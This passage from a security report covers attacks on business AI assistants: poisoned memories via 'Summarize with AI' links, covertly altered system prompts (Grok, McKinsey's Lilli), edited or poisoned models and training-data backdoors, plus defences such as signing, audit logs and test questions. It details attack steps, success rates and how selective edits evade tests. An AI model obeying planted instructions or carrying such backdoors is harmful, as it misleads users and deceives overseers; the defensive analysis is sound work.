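This chain could break at several points. The assistant might refuse to save the note, or the search might not retrieve it. The model might also write "since you prefer Relecloud", which would give the finance chief a reason to look at the saved memories. But the company's files are unlikely to contain anything that contradicts a planted preference, as the real price list would contradict a forged one. The best check would be to rerun the comparison with memory turned off.

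### When promotion becomes tampering

Microsoft compares the memory prompts to adware, software that keeps showing advertisements on someone's computer, because they persist on the user's side without the user's clear awareness or informed consent. Ordinary marketing, such as a company's web page praising its own product, doesn't change anything in the reader's assistant.

Consent seems the right test for separating tampering from ordinary promotion. Someone who clicks a button labelled "Summarize with AI" has authorised a summary. Saving a lasting preference as well is a change to the pipeline that the person hasn't authorised, which makes it tampering. If the label said "Summarize this and remember us as a source", the same prompt would be ordinary promotion.

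Microsoft advises people to hover over such links before clicking, but few people read a long web address, and the label gives them no reason to try. A marketer could therefore not rely on the objection that nothing is secret because the full prompt is in the link and the user can delete the entry afterwards. Even if the company is a good source, the entry is false because it records the company as the user's choice.

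Intent is harder to judge when a website owner installs a ready-made plugin without reading the prompt inside it, because the plugin's author may be the one who acted deliberately. The effect on the reader is the same, and it can go further than the owner wanted. Microsoft points out that many of these sites have comment sections and forums, and that an assistant told to trust the site may give extra weight to what strangers post there.

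### How often assistants save and use false memories

Before a planted memory changes an answer, it has to pass three steps, which *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) defines separately. The system must write it to memory, retrieve it for a later question and use it in a way that serves the attacker. The chance of a changed answer is therefore

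P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

An attack on an assistant's memory can succeed much more often at one step than it does overall. If an assistant saves a false memory 99% of the time, retrieves it for half of the later questions and changes its answer in half of those cases, the attack affects about a quarter of the answers.

The highest published success rates are for the first step, getting an assistant to save false information to memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used altered documents, web pages and code repositories to make assistants store invented facts about the user. The assistants saved them in up to 99.8% of cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model. Both models are recent, so newer training has evidently not solved the problem of what to save. But these rates cover only the first step, and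 "up to" means they come from the conditions most favourable to the attacker.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that MINJA, an earlier attack presented in 2025, planted its records more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's aim more than 70% of the time, across three models that are now old. The attacker only sent ordinary questions, so the method mainly threatens assistants that keep one memory for many users. TechRadar also cites a January 2026 paper on medical-record agents, which warned that MINJA's results came from idealised conditions.

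An assistant can keep an unauthorised rule without applying it to a decision, so *MemHarmBench* (2026) tracks exposure, retention and later adoption separately.

Many memory systems save only selected information, so planted text must pass this selection and still be easy to retrieve, according to *MemPoison* (2026). Selection can also help the attacker, because a system that condenses a suspicious paragraph may drop the commands and keep the false claim. Someone who later reviews the entry would then see only a short, harmless-looking sentence.

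An assistant's memory tends to become easier to attack as it becomes more useful. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. They also found that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover memory attacks.

### How long a planted entry lasts

A new preference doesn't necessarily replace an old one. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted a preference for unsafe programming patterns, then gave the assistant a different pattern using the same phrasing. The systems kept the planted entry and added the new one. In Google's Gemini, an explicit contradiction seemed to weaken the planted entry's influence, but only if it conflicted strongly with the original. A finance chief who later mentions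 liking another cloud provider may likewise end up with two stored preferences.

An entry can also stay inactive for long periods. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory planted by a single email that takes effect only when the user discusses a sensitive topic such as finance or health. That attack is meant to steal data, but a false supplier preference could likewise stay inactive until the user asks about purchasing, and routine tests on other subjects would not reveal it.

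In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes using a document to plant false facts in Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory. He made Copilot remember that the user was 102 years old and preferred answers in Mandarin Chinese, and it then answered English questions in Mandarin. The only sign of the change was a small "Memory updated" label under the user's message. In another version, Copilot summarised a biography of Einstein and ended by asking whether the information was helpful. Answering either "yes" or "no" triggered the planted instruction to save a memory. Rehberger could also delete genuine memories. Microsoft reported these memory flaws fixed in December 2025.

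Måløy, who later built the self-copying Word document, published a related flaw in June 2026. A malicious web page could make the "Summarise with Copilot" feature save an unwanted memory. iTnews reported that the memory would persist across the victim's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft fixed the flaw for every customer, with no action needed on their part, and Måløy wrote that the attack no longer worked by the time the post appeared.

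Changing the password and ending all active sessions after an account is hacked may not remove false guidance from an assistant's memory. PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers (CVE-2026-24301)* describes a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot, made public in August 2026 and since fixed, in which planted guidance reportedly survived both steps. This makes sense because the attacker no longer needs access to the account once the guidance is stored.

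These cases show that an entry can last until somebody removes it, but they are individual demonstrations and don't measure how often such entries change business decisions.

### Checks before an entry is saved

Rehberger argues that an assistant should save a memory automatically only if the user's original message clearly asked for it, and should otherwise suggest the entry and wait. This rule would have prevented the automatic save in the Mandarin example. It works less well against a link that pre-fills the user's message with a request to save the memory. Waiting for approval also has a weakness, because a user who types "yes" in the chat can approve something they never saw, as in the Einstein example. Confirmation is safer if ordinary software shows the user, outside the conversation, the exact text to be saved. Even then, people who see such requests every day may approve them without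 reading them.

Microsoft (2026) said in June that its classifiers remove malicious content before Copilot writes a memory. Another check, Task Adherence, compares each explicit request to save with what the user intended. A pre-filled prompt could pass that comparison for the same reason it could satisfy Rehberger's rule. Microsoft doesn't say that Task Adherence covers memories Copilot infers by itself.

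Recording the source of each entry would help people judge it. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan), the security company Forcepoint proposes storing every memory with its origin, its date, a risk score and whether the user confirmed it. In the paper's example, hidden text on a web page names a fake company as the official emergency travel provider. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends that company. With a recorded source, the software could identify that the claim came from an unknown website.

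However, the recorded source of a memory entry can be misleading. Faizan rates the company wiki as low risk, but an employee may have copied the false claim into it from an outside source. If the entry came through a "Summarize with AI" link, the record may list the user as the source.

Faizan's score rises when text is meant to shape future behaviour, introduces an unfamiliar supplier or conflicts with an existing memory. If there is a conflict, the system holds the new entry until the user confirms it. This would protect a company that has already saved its real travel provider, but not the finance chief, who has no saved cloud provider to conflict with an entry about Relecloud.

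Forcepoint's post illustrates the idea with a short program whose word-matching is crude. The program adds 25 points for each warning sign and blocks any memory that reaches 50. A true entry calling the company's travel portal "the official booking provider" would score 50 and be blocked even after the user had confirmed it. An unconfirmed statement that Relecloud suits large companies best would score 25 and pass. Faizan presents the program as a concept, not production code. The program contains no language model, and its unprotected assistant repeats the false memory because it is coded to, so the program offers no evidence about how real assistants behave.

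### Finding and removing a planted entry

Expiry dates limit how long a false memory can last. But a 90-day limit would not have helped the finance chief, who made the decision after five weeks, and a much shorter one would delete useful preferences. The preference might also get a new date if the assistant recommends Relecloud and then saves a note about that conversation. Microsoft recommends rechecking memories for relevance, freshness and tampering each time the system retrieves them.

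Users can review their saved memories in Copilot's settings and delete any they don't recognise. This is the most direct remedy, but it only works if people check and the false entry looks odd to them, and a note that someone likes a certain productivity website is easy to accept. A review also can't easily reveal that an attacker has deleted a genuine memory. Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted preference, but the response may instead cite true facts about the product and omit the memory.

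Security teams can search their logs for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". Microsoft has published searches for email, Teams messages and clicks. These searches can find the known kind of button, but they could miss a prompt in another language or with different wording, and an instruction hidden inside a document leaves no such link. Words like "future" and "cite" also appear in harmless prompts. The searches reach back 30 days at most, so an investigator who started on the day of the comparison would miss the finance chief's click, which happened five weeks earlier.

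A log of memory changes would be better evidence than a log of clicks, since a click doesn't prove that the assistant saved anything. In April 2026, Rehberger criticised Microsoft for turning memory on by default while, according to its own documentation, memory actions left no audit records. By June, Microsoft said that Copilot recorded memory updates in companies' audit logs. It said its goal was a full trail from the original content to the saved memory to the later answers.

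Deleting the false entry doesn't correct comparisons the assistant has already written, so the company needs to know when the entry appeared and which documents the assistant wrote after that. Administrators can restrict memory company-wide, and users can turn it off for themselves. Users then lose the convenience of responses based on their remembered habits, but this matters little for an expensive purchase, where they can state their requirements in the request.

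## Rewritten system prompts

The system prompt goes to the model with every user's request, even when memory is off, so changing one line in it can alter everyone's answers.

### What one line controls

A system prompt often sets a model's "tone, rules, or operational context", according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. In a company assistant, it might tell the model to write formally, prefer the finance department's files to web pages, link every figure to its source and refuse questions about salaries.

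Suppose the fictional company is thinking of buying a smaller firm. The firm's documents mention three risks: its largest customer may leave, its pension fund is short of money, and it may have to clean up polluted land at a former factory.

| | Original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for acquisition summaries | List every risk in the documents and cite the page. | List every risk to revenue in the documents and cite the page. |
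| Risks in the summary | Customer, pension fund, polluted land | Customer |

Adding two words to the system prompt removes two of the three risks from the summary. The summary contains no false statement, and its citation leads to the right page. Nobody has changed the documents or the model, so checking them would reveal nothing. Colleagues who compare their summaries will find that the summaries agree, because the same rule shaped all of them.

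### Altered rules and altered examples

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) tested altered system prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks included scoring the mood of sentences, recognising spam and finding security flaws in code. Direct instructions, such as to lower every score or treat all code as safe, were highly effective in every task. Guo and Cai suggest that models comply because such instructions are clear and easy to carry out, and break no rules.

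System prompts often include worked examples, and Guo and Cai altered those too. One set compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers. Each example still reached the right answer, but a model that copied the method would decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would find no mistake. The faulty examples generally misled models that answer directly. They were less effective on large reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and worked poorly on the smallest one.

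Asking the model to think step by step didn't protect it in the decimal test, but spelling out the correct steps did. A manager who asks about pensions and clean-up costs by name might therefore recover some of what the altered rule removed. Guo and Cai rate each method only as highly, partly or not effective, without success rates, and the models they tested are now old.

### Unapproved changes to Grok

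Elon Musk's company xAI has said that someone changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval at least twice in 2025. In February, an employee added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said the employee thought the change would help and hadn't asked anyone. The change counts as tampering because it was unauthorised, even if the employee meant well. Users found the line because xAI let them read Grok's prompts, and the company removed it.

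In May, another change made Grok bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to users on the social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok did so even when people asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said the change had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

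People noticed the May change within a day because the replies were public and wildly off topic. A company assistant answers each employee privately, and its summaries would stay on topic under the altered acquisition rule.

Outsiders can also change an assistant's trusted instructions through software that users install. *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes Haiou, a package for removing restrictions from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. Haiou also rewrites the agent's instructions to make it insert advertisements for another company's AI service. Check Point, the security company that found Haiou, calls this "prompt adware". The method needs only text and configuration files, so a scan for malicious programs could miss it.

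### CodeWall's report on Lilli

The best-known warning about system prompts in a business concerns Lilli, the assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff of more than 40,000. Consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the security company used an autonomous AI agent to hack Lilli in February 2026. The agent started with no login details, but CodeWall said that within two hours it could read and change the entire production database, the one the live system uses.

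The flaw was a form of SQL injection, a long-known weakness. Some parts of Lilli's interface accepted requests without a login, and one of these put text from the request into a database command. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told the technology news site The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

CodeWall listed 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts among the data it could reach. It said the database also held Lilli's system prompts, which controlled how the assistant answered, cited sources and refused requests. CodeWall wrote that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" with a single command. It did not report doing this, and it described its testing as "verification-only".

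| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Lilli had a security flaw | CodeWall reported it, and McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability |
| The flaw gave read and write access to the whole database | CodeWall reported it but published no proof |
| The database held the system prompts | CodeWall reported it, and McKinsey's public statement doesn't address it |
| An attacker could have changed Lilli's advice | CodeWall inferred it from the two claims above |
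| Somebody did change a prompt | Neither company reported this |

Some later accounts blur these distinctions. In *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), Jon Iwry of Wharton's Accountable AI Lab writes that the agent gained access to 95 writable system prompts. CodeWall itself reports 95 "configs", which include both system prompts and model settings. CodeWall also lists the configs among what its agent found beyond the database, but then says the prompts were in the database. It is therefore unclear how many prompts an attacker could have rewritten.

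### McKinsey's response and the doubts

According to its timeline, CodeWall found the flaw on 28 February and reported it on 1 March. The next day, McKinsey closed the parts of the interface that needed no login. McKinsey said in its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, that it had fixed the problem "within hours" of confirming it. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

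That statement is about confidentiality. McKinsey didn't say whether it had checked the prompts for changes. An intruder could rewrite a prompt without opening any client files, though no public evidence suggests that anyone did.

In *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), the security analyst Edward Kiledjian finds the flaw credible but its claimed scale unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other technical proof, and its totals could count the records the agent retrieved or just those the database contained. Kiledjian also questions the two-hour timeline, and whether McKinsey's policy of accepting reports from outside researchers authorised anyone to explore a live database. Price says it did. Kiledjian had no inside information either, and presents the article as opinion.

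Access to the files is also disputed. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored them separately and that they were "never at risk" (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*). By this account, CodeWall accessed a list of file names but not the documents.

CodeWall was also promoting its automated security testing, which its post ends by inviting companies to try. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as a "calling card". Price, who told the Financial Times that he was CodeWall's only employee, had an obvious reason to present the largest numbers he could. He also told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the post before publication. If they did, a large error is less likely, but McKinsey hasn't publicly endorsed the figures.

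### An old flaw and a valuable target

Michael D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI testing company Promptfoo, sees the case as an ordinary application-security failure. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure Than a Model Jailbreak*, he points out that nobody had to trick the model. The reported weaknesses were missing login requirements, unsafe database commands and poor checks on which records each user could see. Security teams have dealt with all of these for decades.

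CodeWall calls prompts "Crown Jewel assets" that companies rarely protect with access controls or version history. Iwry argues that write access to prompts, which the flaw exposed, threatens the integrity of a firm's decisions because consultants would keep trusting an assistant whose instructions had changed.

The first account explains how an attacker could get in, and the second explains what the attacker could do next. D'Angelo accepts both, writing that the AI layer changed the damage a break-in could do but was not the way in. Fixing the database flaw would have protected the prompts from this attack. Grok is a better argument for giving prompts their own protection, because the person who changed its prompt needed no software flaw, so a fix like this would not have prevented the change.

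Calling system prompts a new kind of asset is a slight exaggeration, because companies have long kept settings in databases, such as tax rates and approval limits, that change what their software does. But a program can check that a tax rate falls within a sensible range. That kind of check wouldn't catch a prompt that asks for "every risk to revenue" and so leaves out the pension fund, because the instruction is valid.

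### Controls on prompts and settings

No single control covers every way a system prompt can be changed. The table compares three: an outsider exploits a flaw like Lilli's, an employee skips approval, or a reviewer approves a change without seeing its effect.

| Control | Outsider using a database flaw | Employee skipping approval | Approved change with a harmful effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate storage for prompts | Blocks it, unless the flaw reaches that store too | Little effect | No effect |
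| Restricted write access | Blocks it if the exposed program can only read prompts | Blocks employees without editing rights | No effect |
| Version history | Reveals it if the history includes direct database edits | Shows what changed and who did it | Helps to trace and undo it |
| Review before release | No effect, because the attacker goes around it | Works only if nobody can release a prompt without it | May catch it |
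| Signature checked at load time | Blocks it | Blocks it, unless the employee can sign prompts | No effect |
| Fixed test questions | May reveal it | May reveal it | May reveal it |

If CodeWall is right, a part of Lilli that only needed to record searches could also change the assistant's instructions. Like the compiler in Hardy's story, it had more authority than its job required. If its database account had had read-only access to the prompts, the same flaw might still have exposed them, but an attacker couldn't have used it to change them.

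A prompt's version history may include every edit made through the settings page but miss changes made by commands sent straight to the database. CodeWall claimed that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", but Kiledjian considers this too absolute because some companies log changes inside the database. To be reliable, the log must also be stored where the attacker can't edit it.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers this kind of record. According to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), under the code, developers should log changes to system prompts and other settings, and publish hashes for a model's components. A hash is a checksum that changes if even one letter changes.

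The same method works for prompts. The company calculates and stores the hash of the approved prompt, and the software calculates the hash again whenever it loads the prompt. If the two don't match, the software doesn't start the assistant or returns to the last approved version. However, an attacker who can rewrite the prompt may also be able to replace the stored hash.

A digital signature closes that gap. The person who approves the prompt signs it with a secret key kept on another system, and the software checks the signature with a public key, which can't create signatures. The signed text should include a version number, or an attacker could restore an old prompt whose signature is still valid. It should also cover the worked examples and search settings, since D'Angelo notes that changing the data that guides a search can change what the model receives.

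### What test questions miss

After each change to the prompt, a company can ask the assistant the same questions and compare the answers with ones it knows to be right. This tests whether an approved prompt works well, which signatures and access limits can't show.

Such tests can miss harmful changes, as an accident at Anthropic shows. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to its programming agent's system prompt in April 2026 to make replies shorter. Several weeks of internal testing showed no problem. After release, broader tests that removed prompt lines one at a time found a 3% drop in one measure of performance, and Anthropic withdrew the line within four days of releasing it. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to that prompt and releases riskier changes gradually.

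Nobody at Anthropic was trying to hide the effect. An attacker could choose a change that affects very few questions. If it affects a share *p* of them, and a company picks *n* test questions at random, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a change affects 1% of questions, a test of 50 questions has about a 39% chance of including an affected one, and a test of 300 has about a 95% chance. The comparison also has to detect the problem. A test that checks only for false statements would pass the acquisition summary, so the expected answer has to list the facts that must appear.

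Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, showed that a system prompt can be this selective. With their altered prompts, GPT-4o-mini scored 52 out of 100 for accuracy on chosen questions, compared with 99 under a hand-written prompt, and 71 on other questions, compared with 68. They tried only ten target questions on that model, which is small and old. On some open models the other answers also got worse, which a broad test might have caught. When automatic reviewers, including GPT-5, read the altered prompts, they flagged fewer than 7% of them.

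An attacker who knows the test questions can avoid them, so a company should keep some of them secret and replace them periodically. It should also run the tests on a schedule, because someone who edits the database directly won't trigger tests that run only after official changes.

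## Altered models and poisoned training data

An assistant can have a sound system prompt and genuine documents and still give false answers, because someone has tampered with the model itself. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company can end up with altered weights in three ways:

- **Direct editing** rewrites a stored fact in a finished model. The risk arises when a company downloads a model from a public site.
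- **Poisoned fine-tuning data** adds false examples to the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. The examples may come from an outside dataset or from the company's own records. If hidden text has halved the figures in a set of saved reports, for example, fine-tuning on those reports teaches the model the false figures.
- **Poisoned pre-training data** adds harmful text to the huge collection, mostly from the public web, on which a developer first trains a model. Companies that use the model rarely see this text.

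### How an edit changes one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) treat a fact as a link between a subject and an object, such as the Space Needle and Seattle. To find where a model stores such links, they gave GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, 1,000 factual statements. Scrambling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored the model's internal values at one location at a time. Doing this in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those percentage points.

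"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that parts of the model's middle layers work like a lookup table. A subject's name produces a key, the vector *k*, and the layer's weights *W* turn it into a value, *v* = *Wk*, which holds what the model associates with that subject. The paper's editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), finds new weights *Ŵ* for which *Ŵk*₁ = *v*₁, where *k*₁ is the key of the chosen subject and *v*₁ holds the new association. Among the weights that meet this condition, ROME picks those that change the values of other keys least.

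In a test of 10,000 facts, models edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. But ROME changes only one fact at a time, and only in one direction, so a model edited to put the Space Needle in Paris may still name the Space Needle when asked for a landmark in Seattle.

### PoisonGPT

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security used ROME in a demonstration. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe editing GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page disclaimed any link to the real EleutherAI and described the model as intended for research, but did not disclose that Mithril had altered it. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril made the demonstration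 public.

A general test will usually miss a single edited fact unless one of its questions covers that fact. The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen test differed from the original's by only 0.1%, but ToxiGen is about toxic language, so it was unlikely to detect a false fact about the moon. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) provides better evidence. After ROME edits planted misinformation in Llama 3 8B, the model's scores on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

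The misleading name was the weaker part of the attack. Huynh and Hardouin acknowledge that only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its real name, so the misleading name works only on people who overlook the missing letter. The post also promoted a tool for proving where models come from, which Mithril was preparing to launch.

### Fine-tuning plants falsehoods more deeply

Editing a model can change its answer to a direct question but leave related answers unchanged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of planting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, including that cakes usually bake at 450°F (the correct figure is 350°F). The tests included direct questions, tasks in which a fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, and debates in which a second model argued against the fact. AlphaEdit, a newer editing method than ROME,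 did poorly throughout. It often planted one detail or consequence of a claim without the rest.

Fine-tuning worked much better. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues trained models on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The resulting models used most of the false claims in other tasks and defended them in debate. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, making the model reason for longer had almost no effect on its false answers.

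Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This does little to protect a company, because the lies most useful to an attacker are plausible. For example, a false claim that a supplier passed an audit last spring contradicts nothing the model has learned if its original training ended before then.

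Repeating a planted falsehood too often can expose the attack. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models at first justified the falsehood coherently, but with more exposure to it their writing became repetitive and illogical.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used the same fine-tuning method as a baseline for their own method. They trained 25 copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. Scores on three general tests changed no more than chance would explain, but the copies lost much of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. A company could test a downloaded model for this side effect, although nobody has shown that it reliably reveals tampering.

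### The 250-document backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour trained or edited into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that planting one takes little text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed immediately by random text, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

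The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which would mean far more documents for a large model.

This doesn't show that false facts are equally easy to plant. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, whereas a false claim about a well-known company has to outweigh every accurate page about it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples, but it involved no false statements either, and employees would notice gibberish or unexpected German at once.

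The backdoors might not survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one, and the study didn't test whether either would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

The fine-tuning results matter more to a company that trains on its own records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Adding genuine records may therefore do little to weaken the effect of a few planted ones, at least for this kind of backdoor. Souly and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made the older model T5 treat chosen phrases as negative. If a company used a model poisoned this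 way to score supplier reviews, the mention of a supplier's name could lower that supplier's score.

### False medical claims in training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a notice from the US health agency AHRQ, summarises a study by Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. The study simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text, by planting false statements instead of gibberish.

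According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content. This effect is much weaker than that of a reliable backdoor, even though the attack took eight times as many documents. But the attack needed no trigger, so people asking ordinary medical questions could receive the false claims.

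NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the standard public tests for medical models failed to detect the poisoning. The team therefore built a program that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it flagged 91.9% of the harmful content. This percentage doesn't cover false alarms, which matter if staff have to review every flagged answer. The method also needs a trusted reference. Medicine has large ones, but a company would have to build its own from sources such as its accounts and contracts.

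### Planted preferences for a brand

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a slanted business recommendation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models on text that included comments favouring Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, for their largest models (1.3 billion parameters).

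| Planted share of training text | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning, which teaches a raw model to answer requests, removed most of the preference, but less of it in smaller models. With the largest share of planted data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the preference and the largest model kept less than 15%. Commercial models are far bigger, so the result may not apply to them.

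The smallest planted share in the table comes to roughly 520,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Yet a similar amount of text produced a reliable gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' study and a modest, mostly temporary preference in the other. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) also suggests that planting gibberish takes less poisoned data than other attacks. Its gibberish attacks survived later training when they made up only 0.001% of the data. Poisoning 0.1% was enough for three of the four kinds of attack tested to survive.

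Graf and colleagues also estimated how many comments posted on ordinary websites would reach a training collection. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the collection. Automated posting makes that feasible, though websites may block it. The estimate also relies on one developer's published filters and on simulated comments.

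Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, because a good rewrite preserves a sentence's meaning.

### Microsoft's November 2026 warnings

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model's layers, could turn a capable AI agent into a "sleeper agent". Such an agent hides harmful behaviour until something activates it. Small edits can therefore plant behaviour as well as single facts.

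In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) reported that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can cause coding agents to act maliciously. The study covers agents' actions, not how often a poisoned model would misreport a sales figure. Still, the findings are a reason for a company that wants accurate summaries to check both the data it fine-tunes on and the model it starts from.

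### How model tampering compares with a forged document

The table compares the three kinds of model tampering with a false document that an assistant reads when it answers a question.

| Method | Access needed | Precision | How long it lasts | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False document | Permission to add or change something the assistant reads | High, because the attacker chooses the wording | Until someone removes every copy and the index refreshes | Correct or delete the document |
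| Edited model | The model's files, or a victim who downloads an altered copy | High for one direct question, low for related ones | Until someone replaces or repairs the model | Reinstall a trusted copy |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Some of the training examples | High with enough examples, and a trigger can hide it | In every version trained on those examples | Find the bad examples and fine-tune a clean copy again |
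| Poisoned pre-training data | Web pages that a developer may later collect | Low, because the attacker can't choose which pages get through | In every product built on the model, though later training may weaken it | Wait for the developer to retrain, or change models |

For most attackers, a false document is easier to use than poisoned training data. The document can take effect within minutes, while someone who poisons web pages may wait months for a developer to train on them and may never learn whether the attack worked.

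Genuine documents also limit what an altered model can do. In Yang and colleagues' tests, even the weakest model scored close to perfect when given undamaged articles. These models were unaltered, but the result suggests that a correct price list in the prompt would usually override a false price in the weights. The risk is greater when the assistant answers from memory, for example about a supplier's reputation, or when a backdoor changes how it treats the documents.

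### What signatures, records and scans can show

A developer can sign a model's files, just as a company signs a system prompt, so that edits made after release can be detected. But a valid signature can't show that the training data was clean or that the signer is honest. The owners of a fake "EleuterAI" account could validly sign their own altered model, so the company also has to confirm that the key belongs to the developer it meant to trust.

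A dataset record lists where each document came from and when someone collected it. If a source turns out to be bad, a company can use the record to find the affected examples and the models trained on them. Web addresses alone aren't enough, because a page can change after the record is made. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers could buy web addresses listed in datasets that did not include the text itself. Storing a hash of each document would reveal later changes to the text, but not whether the original was true. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in.

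Even a complete record of the training data doesn't prove that a particular model was trained on it. Huynh and Hardouin point out that retraining rarely produces identical weights, because hardware and software introduce randomness, and that it is often too expensive to try. Mithril planned a tool that would provide cryptographic proof linking a model to its data and code.

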